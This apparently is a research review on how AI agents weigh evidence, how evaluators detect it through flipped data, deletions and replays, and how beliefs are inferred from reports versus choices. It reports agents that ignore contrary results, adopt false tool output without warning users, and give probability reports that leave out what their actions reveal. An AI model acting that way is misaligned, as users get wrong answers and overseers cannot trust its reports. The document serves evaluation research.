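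Pham and Tran tested the consequence by giving systems the same question with either correct or corrupted facts. They scored each system by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With one model, methods that tended to follow the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when the facts were correct and −57 to −74 when the decisive fact was wrong. EGA also rewards following the supplied facts, since it requires the agent to follow every flip in the evidence. This is fair only if the agent has reason to take the data at face value. An evaluator could provide that reason by telling the agent to answer from the file even where it contradicts published work.

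A model can also fail by following evidence it should doubt. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in clinical-trial questions and the trial reports with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, a household object or a toxic substance. The nine models tested mostly accepted the altered trials, including trials that reported benefits from heroin or a SIM card. Prompting the models to be sceptical raised the share of "uncertain" answers by no more than 13 percentage points on average for any model. These models would score well on a test that only rewarded changing answers to match the evidence.

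Language models are therefore not stubborn in general. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models keep on their own initial answers when a tool or a user proposes another. A Bayesian reasoner would give its initial odds a weight of one. On arithmetic, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their own answers too little weight. In some logic problems, models judged a proposed answer invalid when asked to check it and then adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases. Here too the models noticed a problem without acting on it, but they gave in to the supplied answer instead of their memory. A question about treating patients with a SIM card has no answer to remember, unlike the single-cell questions, which listed an answer the model already knew.

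### Scores and judges that reward ignoring the change

Zhang and Li also tested the evaluators. They took pairs of runs on flipped data, one that followed the flip and one that did not, and measured how often each evaluator gave the higher score to the run that followed it, counting ties as half. A good evaluator would come near 1, and one that ignored the difference would get 0.5. The benchmark's own scoring got 0.11, meaning it usually favored the run that did not follow the flip.

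That is almost inevitable, because the score measures agreement with the original answer key, which doesn't reflect the edit. The shop in the refund case would have the same problem if it checked every version against one target database state, because an agent that read the flipped record and correctly declined the refund would fail.

Language models acting as judges did no better, even though they also read the trajectory. Given the original key, an Opus 5.5 judge scored 0.12 on the flip comparison and a GPT-5.6-Sol judge scored 0.10. In one run after a withdrawal, Sonnet 5 wrote that the gene in question was absent and that its answer was a low-confidence extrapolation from prior knowledge, but the Opus judge still gave the run 6 out of 10. The researchers then told the judges that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. The score for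 that run fell to 2 out of 10, and the two judges' scores on the flip comparison rose to 0.83 and 0.73.

An evaluator who makes a flip knows the new correct answer and can give the judge a new key, but a language-model judge may not follow it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the arguments of tool calls and found that they did follow the reference. Replacing the reference value with a wrong one lowered their acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges of factual questions often disregard a swapped reference that conflicts with their own knowledge. A key that names PAX7 as the marker of endothelial cells would create such a conflict. For multiple-choice answers, ordinary software can avoid the problem by comparing the letters.

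Strict numerical grading can also hide an agent's response to changed evidence. In one GeneBench-Pro problem, the researchers swapped the patients and the controls, which reverses the sign of the correct answer from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87 on the original and −1.87 on the swapped version. Its answer followed the change exactly, but both estimates were outside the permitted error, so both scored zero. Comparing the second estimate with the negative of the first detects the response.

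### Deleting a document and replaying the run

Zhang and Li built and checked each variant by hand, which limits the method to a few questions. Deleting a document takes no such work. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) applied deletion to a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It could search up to four times per question and saw up to ten passages after each search. For each passage, the researchers went back to the step where the agent read it, removed it and let the agent continue from there.

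They measured how much worse the final answer was in the new run than in the original, how much less relevant material the next search found, and how many more turns the agent needed. They rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added the three. A passage whose removal changes nothing scores 1.4, and a higher score means the passage helped on balance.

For comparison, they measured each passage's static usefulness, which is how much it improves the answer of a model that sees only the question and that passage. The two measures can differ when one passage leads to another. For example, one question is which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. A passage that gives the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party is useless by itself, yet the agent needs the name for its next search.

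Over 23,322 observations, static usefulness barely predicted the effect of a deletion (rank correlation −0.026). In about 36% of the observations, deleting the passage hurt the run even though the passage did not help on its own. The researchers call such passages bridge evidence.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the 36% is not a separate finding. Only 3.3% of the observations showed any static usefulness, so 35.6% would be expected to be bridge evidence even if the two measures were unrelated. It is also hard to find a correlation using a scale on which nearly every passage scores zero or less. They therefore repeated the comparison with the search software's scores, which vary more, and found a correlation of −0.016 in the 9,600 observations where two such scores agreed.

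### What replay noise does to the result

The deletion score assumes that the agent would have repeated its original run without the deletion. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. They acknowledge that this does not make the model fully repeatable, but they report no reruns without a deletion, so how much the runs still vary is unknown.

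Other work suggests that the variation between repeated runs can be large. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) studied the same Qwen model on mathematics problems. He changed one token of a solution, let the model finish, and estimated how much that token mattered. When he repeated identical requests without random sampling in the continuations, 14% of the estimates changed between positive, zero and negative. When the software reprocessed the earlier text, as replay methods usually do, 40% differed from the original estimates. He chose points where the model had nearly picked another token, so the rates would be lower elsewhere. The differences came from rounding, which depends on how the server groups its requests. Software that removes this dependence reduced the disagreement to zero.

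Whole agent runs vary too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that one agent, run ten times on the same set of programming tasks at temperature zero, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them per run.

Matteson found that the errors roughly cancel in averages but not when researchers use the estimates to select individual items. Labelling a passage "bridge evidence" is this kind of selection. The cut-off is zero effect, which is also the typical passage's effect, so a small accidental change can move a passage to either side.

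Two features of the results look like effects of noise. First, deleting a passage improved the final answer by an average of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Chance would produce large changes that nearly cancel, although passages that mislead the agent would also contribute. Second, the researchers report a correlation near zero, and noise in one measure pulls a correlation towards zero. They expect the noise not to affect their overall conclusions because they have so many observations, but more observations do not correct this bias. However, noise could hide a strong correlation only if it made up nearly all the variation in the deletion scores.

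One of their findings does not depend on replay. In the original runs, names that distinguish relevant from irrelevant passages appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This is consistent with a passage helping by supplying a search term, but it is a correlation, and the agent might have taken some of the names from the question or another passage.

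The missing control is a rerun in which the deletion cannot affect the answer. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) happens to include one. In this system for diagnosing rare diseases, one agent ranks the possible diagnoses before several others start work, so removing a later agent cannot change the ranking. Yet the share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis came first shifted by up to 2.5 percentage points, because each rerun produced the ranking anew. A deletion study could measure this variation by rerunning the agent with nothing removed, and count only effects larger than that.

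Repeating the comparison also helps, because one pair of replays gives only a noisy measurement of a decision's effect. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, treat the average over many pairs as recovering that effect. But averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes. Deleting a passage also shortens the text and moves the remaining passages, and if those changes affect the agent, every repetition will include their effect. Replacing the passage with irrelevant text of the same length would reduce this problem.

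In the refund case, an evaluator could delete the billing record in several runs and an irrelevant record, such as a delivery address, in several others. If the agent refunds C2 less often only when the billing record is missing, it was using that record. When the same fact appears twice, deleting one copy changes nothing, so the test can miss that the agent used it. The test also doesn't show whether the agent understood the record. An agent that refunds any charge with a billing record would pass, and the evaluator could detect this only by changing the order number.

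## Where evidence is lost on the way to a conclusion

An agent can open a billing record, respond when an evaluator deletes it, and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. To find out where such an agent goes wrong, it helps to divide the forming of a belief into steps. In the refund case they are:

1. **Noticing a result.** The agent registers that the record gives an order number for C2.
2. **Judging the source.** It decides how far to trust the billing system, and how far to trust the customer.
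3. **Working out what each hypothesis predicts.** If C2 is a duplicate, its order number should match C1's. If it is a separate purchase, the numbers should differ.
4. **Comparing.** The agent checks the number in the record against both predictions.
5. **Revising.** It raises or lowers its confidence that C2 is a duplicate.

These steps are a way of sorting errors, and a model need not carry them out separately or in this order. Working out predictions is trivial for a refund but can be the hardest step in experimental science, because a fault in one part of a system may show up in another.

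### Finding a fault and repairing it

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which an agent must state a belief and then act. Each case is a simulated organism with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. The genes raise or lower one another's activity through a network the agent cannot see. One hidden fault makes the organism ill, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on.

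The agent has 31 experiments, enough to change every gene once with a few to spare. In each one, it can raise, lower or block genes or switch on signals, and it then sees the three traits. When it is ready, it names the faulty component and the kind of fault. This diagnosis is a reported belief, and the agent cannot change it afterwards. The agent can test a repair, which is the action, only after giving this diagnosis. A repair succeeds if the abnormal traits return to their healthy range.

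The researchers invented all the names, so the agents have nothing to recall. According to *LUCA* (2026), which describes the simulation, every gene the agent can observe affects at least one trait, so experiments on these genes have visible effects.

The table shows the results on 20 organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis that names the right component but the wrong kind of fault earns half credit. The repair score is the share of abnormal traits restored.

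| Agent | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 10% |
| Simple program | 10% | 70% |
| No repair attempted | – | 15% |

Opus repaired every organism but diagnosed only about half of them. With 20 organisms the rates are rough, and the 95% interval for Opus's diagnosis score runs from 31% to 79%. GPT-4o shows no real gap, since its repair score is no better than that of doing nothing. (Doing nothing scores above zero because in three organisms the abnormal trait is so close to the healthy range that random noise can move it inside.)

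### Why a repair can work on a wrong diagnosis

Suppose gene A is stuck at high activity and drives up gene B, which pushes a trait above its healthy range. An agent that wrongly concludes that B is stuck will block B, and the trait will return to normal because A's effect no longer reaches it, even though A is still stuck. Several repairs may work on the same organism, so a successful repair doesn't show that the agent found the one correct diagnosis.

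A successful repair is therefore poor evidence of what the agent believes. The simple program in the table blocks each gene once and predicts combinations by adding the separate effects. It has no model of how the genes act on one another, yet it makes more successful repairs than three of the language models.

The order of the task also means that an agent's repair may not follow from the diagnosis it reported. The agent can keep experimenting after it commits to a diagnosis, and may discover that the diagnosis was wrong. Its repair would then rest on a belief it had no chance to report.

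### Evidence the agents had and did not use

To find out why the diagnoses failed, Gogleva and colleagues analysed 420 sessions by the seven models on 60 organisms of three difficulty levels. Because they knew each network, they could simulate every possible fault under every possible experiment. They called a fault an alternative if it produced nearly the same starting traits as the true one. They called an experiment discriminating if its result would differ clearly between the true fault and an alternative.

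Running too few experiments does not explain the failures. Some models ran three times as many experiments as others, and those models tended to diagnose better. But sessions with more experiments than usual for that model ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. The necessary evidence was also usually obtainable, since in 53 of the 60 organisms, some experiment could exclude each alternative.

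Agents also usually obtained the evidence. On the 43 organisms with an alternative that some experiment could exclude, 91% of sessions included at least one discriminating experiment before the diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. Agents ran a median of 16 further experiments after first obtaining the evidence, so it did not come too late. They seem to have found it largely by accident, since 24% of their experiments were discriminating, compared with 19% of experiments chosen at random.

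These figures make the agents' task look easier than it was. A discriminating result may rule out one alternative but not another. More importantly, the researchers used the full network to decide which experiments were discriminating, while the agents had to infer that network from their own results, so an experiment counted as discriminating may not have helped the agents rule anything out. In 14 organisms, only the true fault fitted the starting traits, so anyone who knew the network could have diagnosed it without an experiment. The agents got only 31% of these right.

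In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and changed it in three ways. Each time, the result was closer to what would be expected from the true fault than from a fault in G008. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still named G008. None of the three results was clear enough to count as discriminating, so the agent had ignored only weak hints. After committing to its diagnosis, it ran an experiment that did refute it, in which a trait measured 0.60 instead of the 0.79 expected from a fault in G008. Its repair worked despite the wrong diagnosis.

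### Which step fails

Gogleva and colleagues then replaced the live task with written questions that gave less and less help. For the later questions, they took one real session on each of the 43 organisms and cut the record off just before the diagnosis. Opus 4.6 had run nearly all of these sessions, and all seven models read the same records.

| Test | What the model receives | What it has to do | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
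|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | Two candidate faults, one result, and what each fault predicts | Compare | 97–100% |
| Probe 2 | The same, plus a current hypothesis | Revise it if the result contradicts it | 94–100% |
| | | Keep it if the result supports it | 74–100% |
| Probe 3a | A full record, two candidates, and their predictions for every experiment | Find the deciding result and compare | 88–100% |
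| Probe 3b | The record and the two candidates | Work out the predictions as well | 51–74% |
| Probe 3c | The record alone | Name the fault | 37–77% |
| Live task | Nothing | Run the experiments and name the fault | 9–58% |

Every model did worse on probe 3b than on 3a. The models could find the deciding result in a record of about 22 experiments, compare it with predictions and revise a hypothesis, as long as someone else had worked out the predictions. The drop was about as large with records from Qwen's sessions, so it does not depend on how Opus investigates.

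The scores on probe 3b look better than they are, because random guessing would score about 50%. The model chooses between two faults, and only one of the 301 answers said that the model could not tell. Four of the seven models had scores statistically compatible with guessing.

However, probe 3b may measure more than the ability to work out predictions. Qwen picked the right fault in 53% of the records when given two candidates, but named it in 77% of the same records when given none. A model that can name the fault should be able to pick it out of two. A plausible wrong candidate may have misled Qwen, or part of the difference may be chance, since there were only 43 questions. The 77% result is also a partial answer to the objection about hidden networks. Guessing would rarely succeed with dozens of possible faults, so most of the records must have contained enough evidence for a reader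 who had never seen the network to diagnose the fault.

When models compare results with predictions, they can mistake an uninformative result for evidence. The researchers included results that could not distinguish between the two faults because the predicted numbers were nearly the same. Models recognised this only 30% to 53% of the time, and when they didn't, they usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer. When they already had a hypothesis, they abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases.

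The weaker models also lose evidence by choosing poor experiments. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the organisms when it chose the experiments itself and 37% when it worked from the records, while Opus scored 58% both ways. Successful agents had usually both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause. Agents were right in 71% of the sessions where they did both, and in 4% of those where they changed it in only one direction. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it twice, so the second test may result from a good hypothesis rather than lead to one.

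### Ignored evidence in laboratory tasks

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for points where agents lost evidence in more realistic work. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Their tasks included identifying ions in a solution, working out molecular structures from spectra, running simulations and operating an atomic force microscope.

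The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 code the trajectories, which they call traces, by reading them in overlapping windows of 20 messages. It labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, commitment or final answer. In a second pass, it linked the steps, for example connecting a test to the evidence it produced, or evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. It had to support every label and link with a quotation from the trace. The researchers then searched the resulting graphs for predefined patterns.

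| Pattern | What it means | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief | The agent never revises a hypothesis | 71% |
| Evidence non-uptake | The agent obtains a result and never uses it | 68% |
| Untested claim | The agent never tests one of its hypotheses | 53% |
| Refutation-driven revision | Contrary evidence leads to a new hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

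Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 tasks. This does not mean that they ignored most of their evidence.

Some of the coded failures are clear. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 proposed a molecule with an isopropyl group. Its simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to simulation errors and submitted the same molecule. Simulations can misplace a signal, but the number of hydrogens follows from the proposed structure, so simulation error was a poor explanation. The agent noticed the result and compared it correctly, but did not revise its answer.

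Most cases are less clear, because the researchers could not say what each result implied about each hypothesis. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, but its trace still counts as showing a fixed belief. An unused result may also be irrelevant. Under the coding rules, every tool result counted as evidence, even a list of files, and unused evidence was more common in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that called for hypotheses (60%). Sonnet left evidence unused in 81% of its traces and GPT-OSS in only 35%, although Sonnet performed best and was the most likely to revise a hypothesis after contrary evidence. Sonnet also made more tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused.

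The coding can also miss evidence that an agent used without mentioning it. The coding model was instructed to rely on explicit text and to leave out a link when in doubt, and every missing link makes non-uptake look more common. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 96% of the labels and links, but they were checking what the model had produced, so this figure doesn't measure what it left out. The paper is also inconsistent about some rates. In its main table, Sonnet revises after contrary evidence in 41% of traces, but the text of the same appendix gives 4%.

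An experiment in the same study does not depend on the coding. The researchers gave agents the beginning of a successful run to continue. The first one or two steps were enough to help in workflows such as training a model to predict material properties. When the task was to identify ions or molecules, agents improved only if they were given the run up to one or two steps before the end, when most of the interpretation had already been done. This fits the organism study, in which models did well once someone else had worked out what the hypotheses predicted.

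### Believing an unreliable source

In both studies, the tools generally returned accurate results, but the agents failed to draw the right conclusions from them. An agent can also read a source correctly and reach a false conclusion because the source is false. The first kind of agent should give its source more weight, and the second should give it less.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates two ways a model can fail when judging a source. The model may misjudge how reliable a news site is, or it may judge correctly but then make too little use of that judgement.

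In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found many cases of unused judgement. They gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the key comparisons, one source disagreed with the other three. The researchers varied whether that source gave no support for its figure, described a sensible method, added valid statistics, or added impossible ones. In one impossible example, the source claimed a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400 customers, although an interval that narrow would require millions.

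They measured the influence of the dissenting source as

influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenter's figure and c is the average of the others. A value of 0 means that the model follows the majority, and 1 that it follows the dissenter. In one run the majority said about 82% and the dissenter 49%. Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the interval "seems unrealistically precise", then estimated 52% to 55%, which is an influence of 0.8 to 0.9.

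When the models reviewed the dissenter's claim by itself, they identified the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. Within the thread, they questioned it in their written reasoning in only 12% to 29% of runs, and even when they did, they still endorsed the source roughly half to three quarters of the time. Across all three subject areas, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method raised the source's influence 74% as much as adding valid ones did. This pooled figure combines failures to act on a detectable error with failures to detect it. In the marketing scenario, the models mostly lacked the ability to detect the statistical error, since none caught it more than 23% of the time even in isolation.

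Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the statistics, and concluded that these prompts produce blanket scepticism. For Opus 4.5, however, a checklist of the exact errors to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid statistics only from 0.68 to 0.50. The checklist made Opus trust valid statistics somewhat less, but it also made Opus distinguish them from impossible ones.

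### False search results and faulty tools

Unlike a model with a fixed thread, an agent can look for more evidence. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do so when a search result is false. They generated 15,476 articles about invented events and removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. In half the runs, they placed one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. The true articles were still available, and agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

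With a false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, and o3's from 48% to 17%. The models remained confident in their wrong answers, and GPT-5 made about as many tool calls per question with the article (6.6) as without it (6.5). People using the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one of the four invented worlds.

Agents failed both after one or two tool calls and after very long searches. An agent that stops at the false article never reads accurate information, while one that reads both sides and believes the false article has weighed the evidence badly. The record of which articles an agent opened can distinguish these cases, which average accuracy combines. The study does not show that the false article's top position caused the failures, because the researchers never placed the article lower down.

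A drop in accuracy could simply mean that the agent lost the benefit of searching. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, therefore added a condition in which the tools returned no evidence. The prompt, tools and loop stayed the same. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, scored from 0 to 100 by the overlap of words with the correct answer, the results were:

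| Model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Both agents did much worse with misleading evidence than with none. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches returned correct pages, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1. These scores do not show that the agents believed anything false, because the misleading evidence in the table consisted of paragraphs from the wrong pages, and an agent that reported finding no answer in them would also score close to zero.

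Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, solved this problem by planting a specific false answer in the tool results and checking whether it appeared in the agent's final answer. Across 14 models, agents adopted a plausible false answer from web search in 68% of runs. They did so in 56% of runs even on questions they had answered correctly without tools. Agents adopted even an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in 13% of runs. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the plausible false answers on a smaller set of questions.

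Some of this trust is reasonable, since a search engine is usually a better guide than a model's memory to who holds an office today. It is harder to justify for facts that never change, where false results still replaced a correct answer more than half the time. For example, every model initially answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II. Kawada and Kellis found that the same unreliable evidence turns from helpful to harmful as a model's own competence rises.

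The right amount of trust is easier to determine when the question states how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a test in which two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading which option a predictor had chosen and how accurate the predictor was. At 25% accuracy, which is chance level, the prediction should have no effect on the model's answer, and at 0% it should make the model less likely to choose that option. Both models moved towards the predictor's option in both cases.

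Agents often notice that a tool is wrong. When Yang and colleagues corrupted the output of an arithmetic program, nearly every model made more tool calls than usual. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that extra calls do not guarantee recovery, because an agent may repeat the same calculation or consult the same faulty source. An evaluator has to track which results were false, what correct evidence arrived later, and which answer the agent finally gave.

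Agents that noticed a conflict also did not always revise their answers. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models gave the corrupted number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and included the correct number 64% to 73% of the time. Across all 14 models, only 4% of the answers that passed on false content from search or arithmetic included a warning to the user. Telling agents to verify conflicting results reduced the adoption of false arithmetic from 40% to 30%, and of false search results from 75% to 70%. An agent that writes down the correct number and then reports the false one may have believed the tool or only passed on its output, and the final answer is the same either way.

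## Inferring belief from reports and choices

An agent's reports and choices can both mislead an evaluator about its beliefs. Whatever a refund agent believes about charge C2, it may say the charge is a duplicate because the customer wants to hear that, or issue the refund because refunds cost little.

### A choice reflects belief and costs together

Let p be the probability that the agent gives to C2 being a duplicate. Suppose a wrong refund costs 1 and a wrong refusal costs r. A refund is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. A refusal is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × r. An agent that minimises expected cost issues the refund when

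p ≥ 1 / (1 + r)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If r is 3, the threshold is 0.25, and an agent with a belief of 0.3 refunds C2. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 0.67, and an agent with a belief of 0.7 refunds C2. The first agent thinks C2 is probably a separate purchase and the second thinks it is probably a duplicate, but the shop's records show the same refund. A single choice therefore fits many pairs of belief and cost, which is known as the identification problem.

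The philosopher Frank Ramsey faced the same problem with people in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, which proposed measuring belief by how a person is willing to act. His solution was to measure the person's values first, using gambles on an event that the person considers as likely as not and has no stake in. The odds that the person accepts on other events then reveal their degrees of belief. Leonard Savage later proved that choices satisfying certain consistency axioms fit exactly one set of probabilities, as Keeling and Street (2024) summarise in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

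That uniqueness depends on an outcome having the same value in every state of the world. Suppose an agent cares twice as much about a point won when C2 is a duplicate as about a point lost when it is not. It will accept the same bets as an agent that values all points equally but thinks the odds of a duplicate are twice as high. Economists call such values state-dependent, and an evaluator cannot distinguish them from beliefs by observing bets alone.

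Choices are even harder to interpret when the agent can also pass the case to a human. If doing so carries a penalty of 0.2 and r is 3, the agent should refuse the refund only when p is below 0.07 and issue it only when p is above 0.8. An agent that passes nearly every case to a human may be unsure about the charges, or it may treat mistakes as very serious.

### Bracketing a belief by changing the costs

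An evaluator can estimate the agent's belief more closely by telling it the cost of each mistake and varying those costs. Suppose the agent refunds C2 when told that a wrong refusal costs 4 times as much as a wrong refund, but not when told that it costs twice as much. The thresholds are 0.20 and 0.33, so p lies between them. Testing more values of r can narrow this range. To locate beliefs above 0.5, the evaluator has to use values of r below 1, which make a wrong refund the worse mistake.

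This method assumes that the agent adopts the penalties stated in the prompt. If it treats wrong refusals as three times as bad as the prompt says, the same two choices imply that p is between 0.08 and 0.14. The method also assumes that the agent's belief stays the same when the penalties change and that its choices are not too random.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether models weigh errors and deferrals as instructed. For each patient, they asked four models to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer, and separately asked for the probability of disease. They used these probabilities and decisions to estimate how heavily each model weighed a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. They then told the models which weights to use and repeated the estimate.

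The weights usually moved in the requested direction, but some stopped well short of the target and others went past it. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, in 25% for GPT-5 with minimal effort, and even more often for DeepSeek R1. A bracket that takes the stated r at face value could therefore be badly wrong for these models.

Asking the models for their costs does not help much. Yamin and colleagues correctly predicted only 24% to 58% of a model's decisions when they combined its reported probabilities with its reported costs. Costs estimated from the decisions predicted 61% to 82% correctly. The estimated costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, but the reported costs still predicted decisions poorly.

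Newer models may be better at following an instructed decision threshold. Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief at which a model switches from one action to the other and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described in terms of costs.

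### Why a report needs checking

Experimenters who study people often pay them for accurate forecasts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a payment based on the Brier score. A person who announces the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not. If the person's degree of belief is b, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(b − x), so it is highest when x equals b, which gives someone who wants money a reason to report their belief truthfully.

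A language model cannot receive the payment, and the promise of it may not affect the model's answers. An evaluator can still tell a model that squared error will determine its score, as the same researchers did in an earlier paper. This instruction changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the question did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's answers more than twice as much as repetition did. Stable answers are reassuring, but a model unaffected by incentives would give them even if its reports were insincere.

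*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks reports against actions without assuming how the model weighs possible outcomes. The researchers ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, so that the reported number cannot influence the decision. They also know the true answer for each case. If the report expresses the belief behind the decision, the data should meet two conditions.

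**Sufficiency.** The report should contain everything that the action reveals about the outcome. Let θ be 1 if C2 is a duplicate and 0 if not, let p now be the reported probability, and let a be the action. Then

Pr(θ = 1 | p, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | p)

Suppose an agent reports a 0.6 probability that each of 100 charges is a duplicate, and 60 of them are. It refunds 50 charges, including 40 duplicates, and refuses the other 50, including 20 duplicates. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the charges rated 0.6 are duplicates. But when it acts, the agent distinguishes likelier duplicates from less likely ones, which it doesn't do in its reports. Yamin and colleagues write that such agents must "know more than they say".

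**Monotonicity.** As the reported probability rises, the agent should move steadily towards actions that are worth more if the event is true. Let q(a, p) be the share of cases with report p in which the agent takes action a. Let d(a) be the value of that action when θ is 1, minus its value when θ is 0. For any two reports p < p′,

Σ q(a, p) d(a) ≤ Σ q(a, p′) d(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. In the medical tasks, d might be 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. Since the researchers do not know a model's values, they divide the reports into five groups from low to high and search for any set of values that makes the sum rise from each group to the next.

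Any agent meets both conditions if its choices maximise expected value minus a penalty that depends only on how often it takes each action. This includes agents that choose somewhat randomly or prefer to stay near a default policy. Yamin and colleagues also prove that if the data meet both conditions, some agent of roughly this kind could sincerely hold the reported beliefs and behave exactly as the model did.

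The proof excludes agents whose values depend directly on the evidence. Otherwise any behaviour could be explained trivially by saying that the agent likes doing whatever it did. Suppose a refund agent likes refunding charges with matching order numbers and has no view on whether they are duplicates. Its choices could be identical to those of an agent that infers duplicates from order numbers. Yamin and colleagues count the information in such a preference as part of the belief, because no choice could separate the two.

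### Results on medical cases

The researchers applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used 200 cases for each condition and repeated the questions five times. The models were again GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency. To see how much the failures mattered, the researchers trained one predictor of the true diagnosis on the reported probability alone and another on both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

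| Model | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. For DeepSeek on crying infants, adding the action made the predictions slightly worse, although the statistical test had found a violation there too. The stronger models' reports therefore seem to leave out a little of what their decisions reveal, though the amount is uncertain.

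Monotonicity held more often than sufficiency. Nine combinations showed a clear rise in every step where the model's choices changed. Six were compatible with a flat or rising pattern, and one, Llama on fever, violated monotonicity. Meeting one condition is little evidence of meeting the other. On crying infants, Llama had both the strongest monotonic pattern and the largest violation of sufficiency in the statistical test. Its decisions followed the order of its reports but also contained a good deal of information that the reports did not.

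A model can also pass the sufficiency test by always taking the same action, since a constant action gives no information. In their study of costs, Yamin and colleagues found that the models almost always deferred on some of these tasks. A refund agent that hands every case to a human would also pass, and the result would be just as uninformative.

### Noise and rounding

A sincere agent can fail the sufficiency test if it reports its belief imprecisely. Suppose the agent rounds its reports to one decimal place and has a threshold of 0.7 for issuing refunds. It reports 0.7 whether its belief that a charge is a duplicate is 0.66 or 0.74, but issues a refund only at 0.74. The refund decision therefore shows which side of the threshold the belief was on, information that is missing from the rounded report. If the agent's beliefs are calibrated, 74% of the refunded charges with this report will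 be duplicates, compared with 66% of the refused ones.

Rounding of this size has a small effect. In the example, if the two beliefs were equally common, knowing the action would reduce the squared error by less than 1%. Random variation matters more. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the reports had an average standard deviation of about 0.1. The report and the decision came from separate conversations, so they work like two noisy readings of one belief and together predict the outcome better than one alone.

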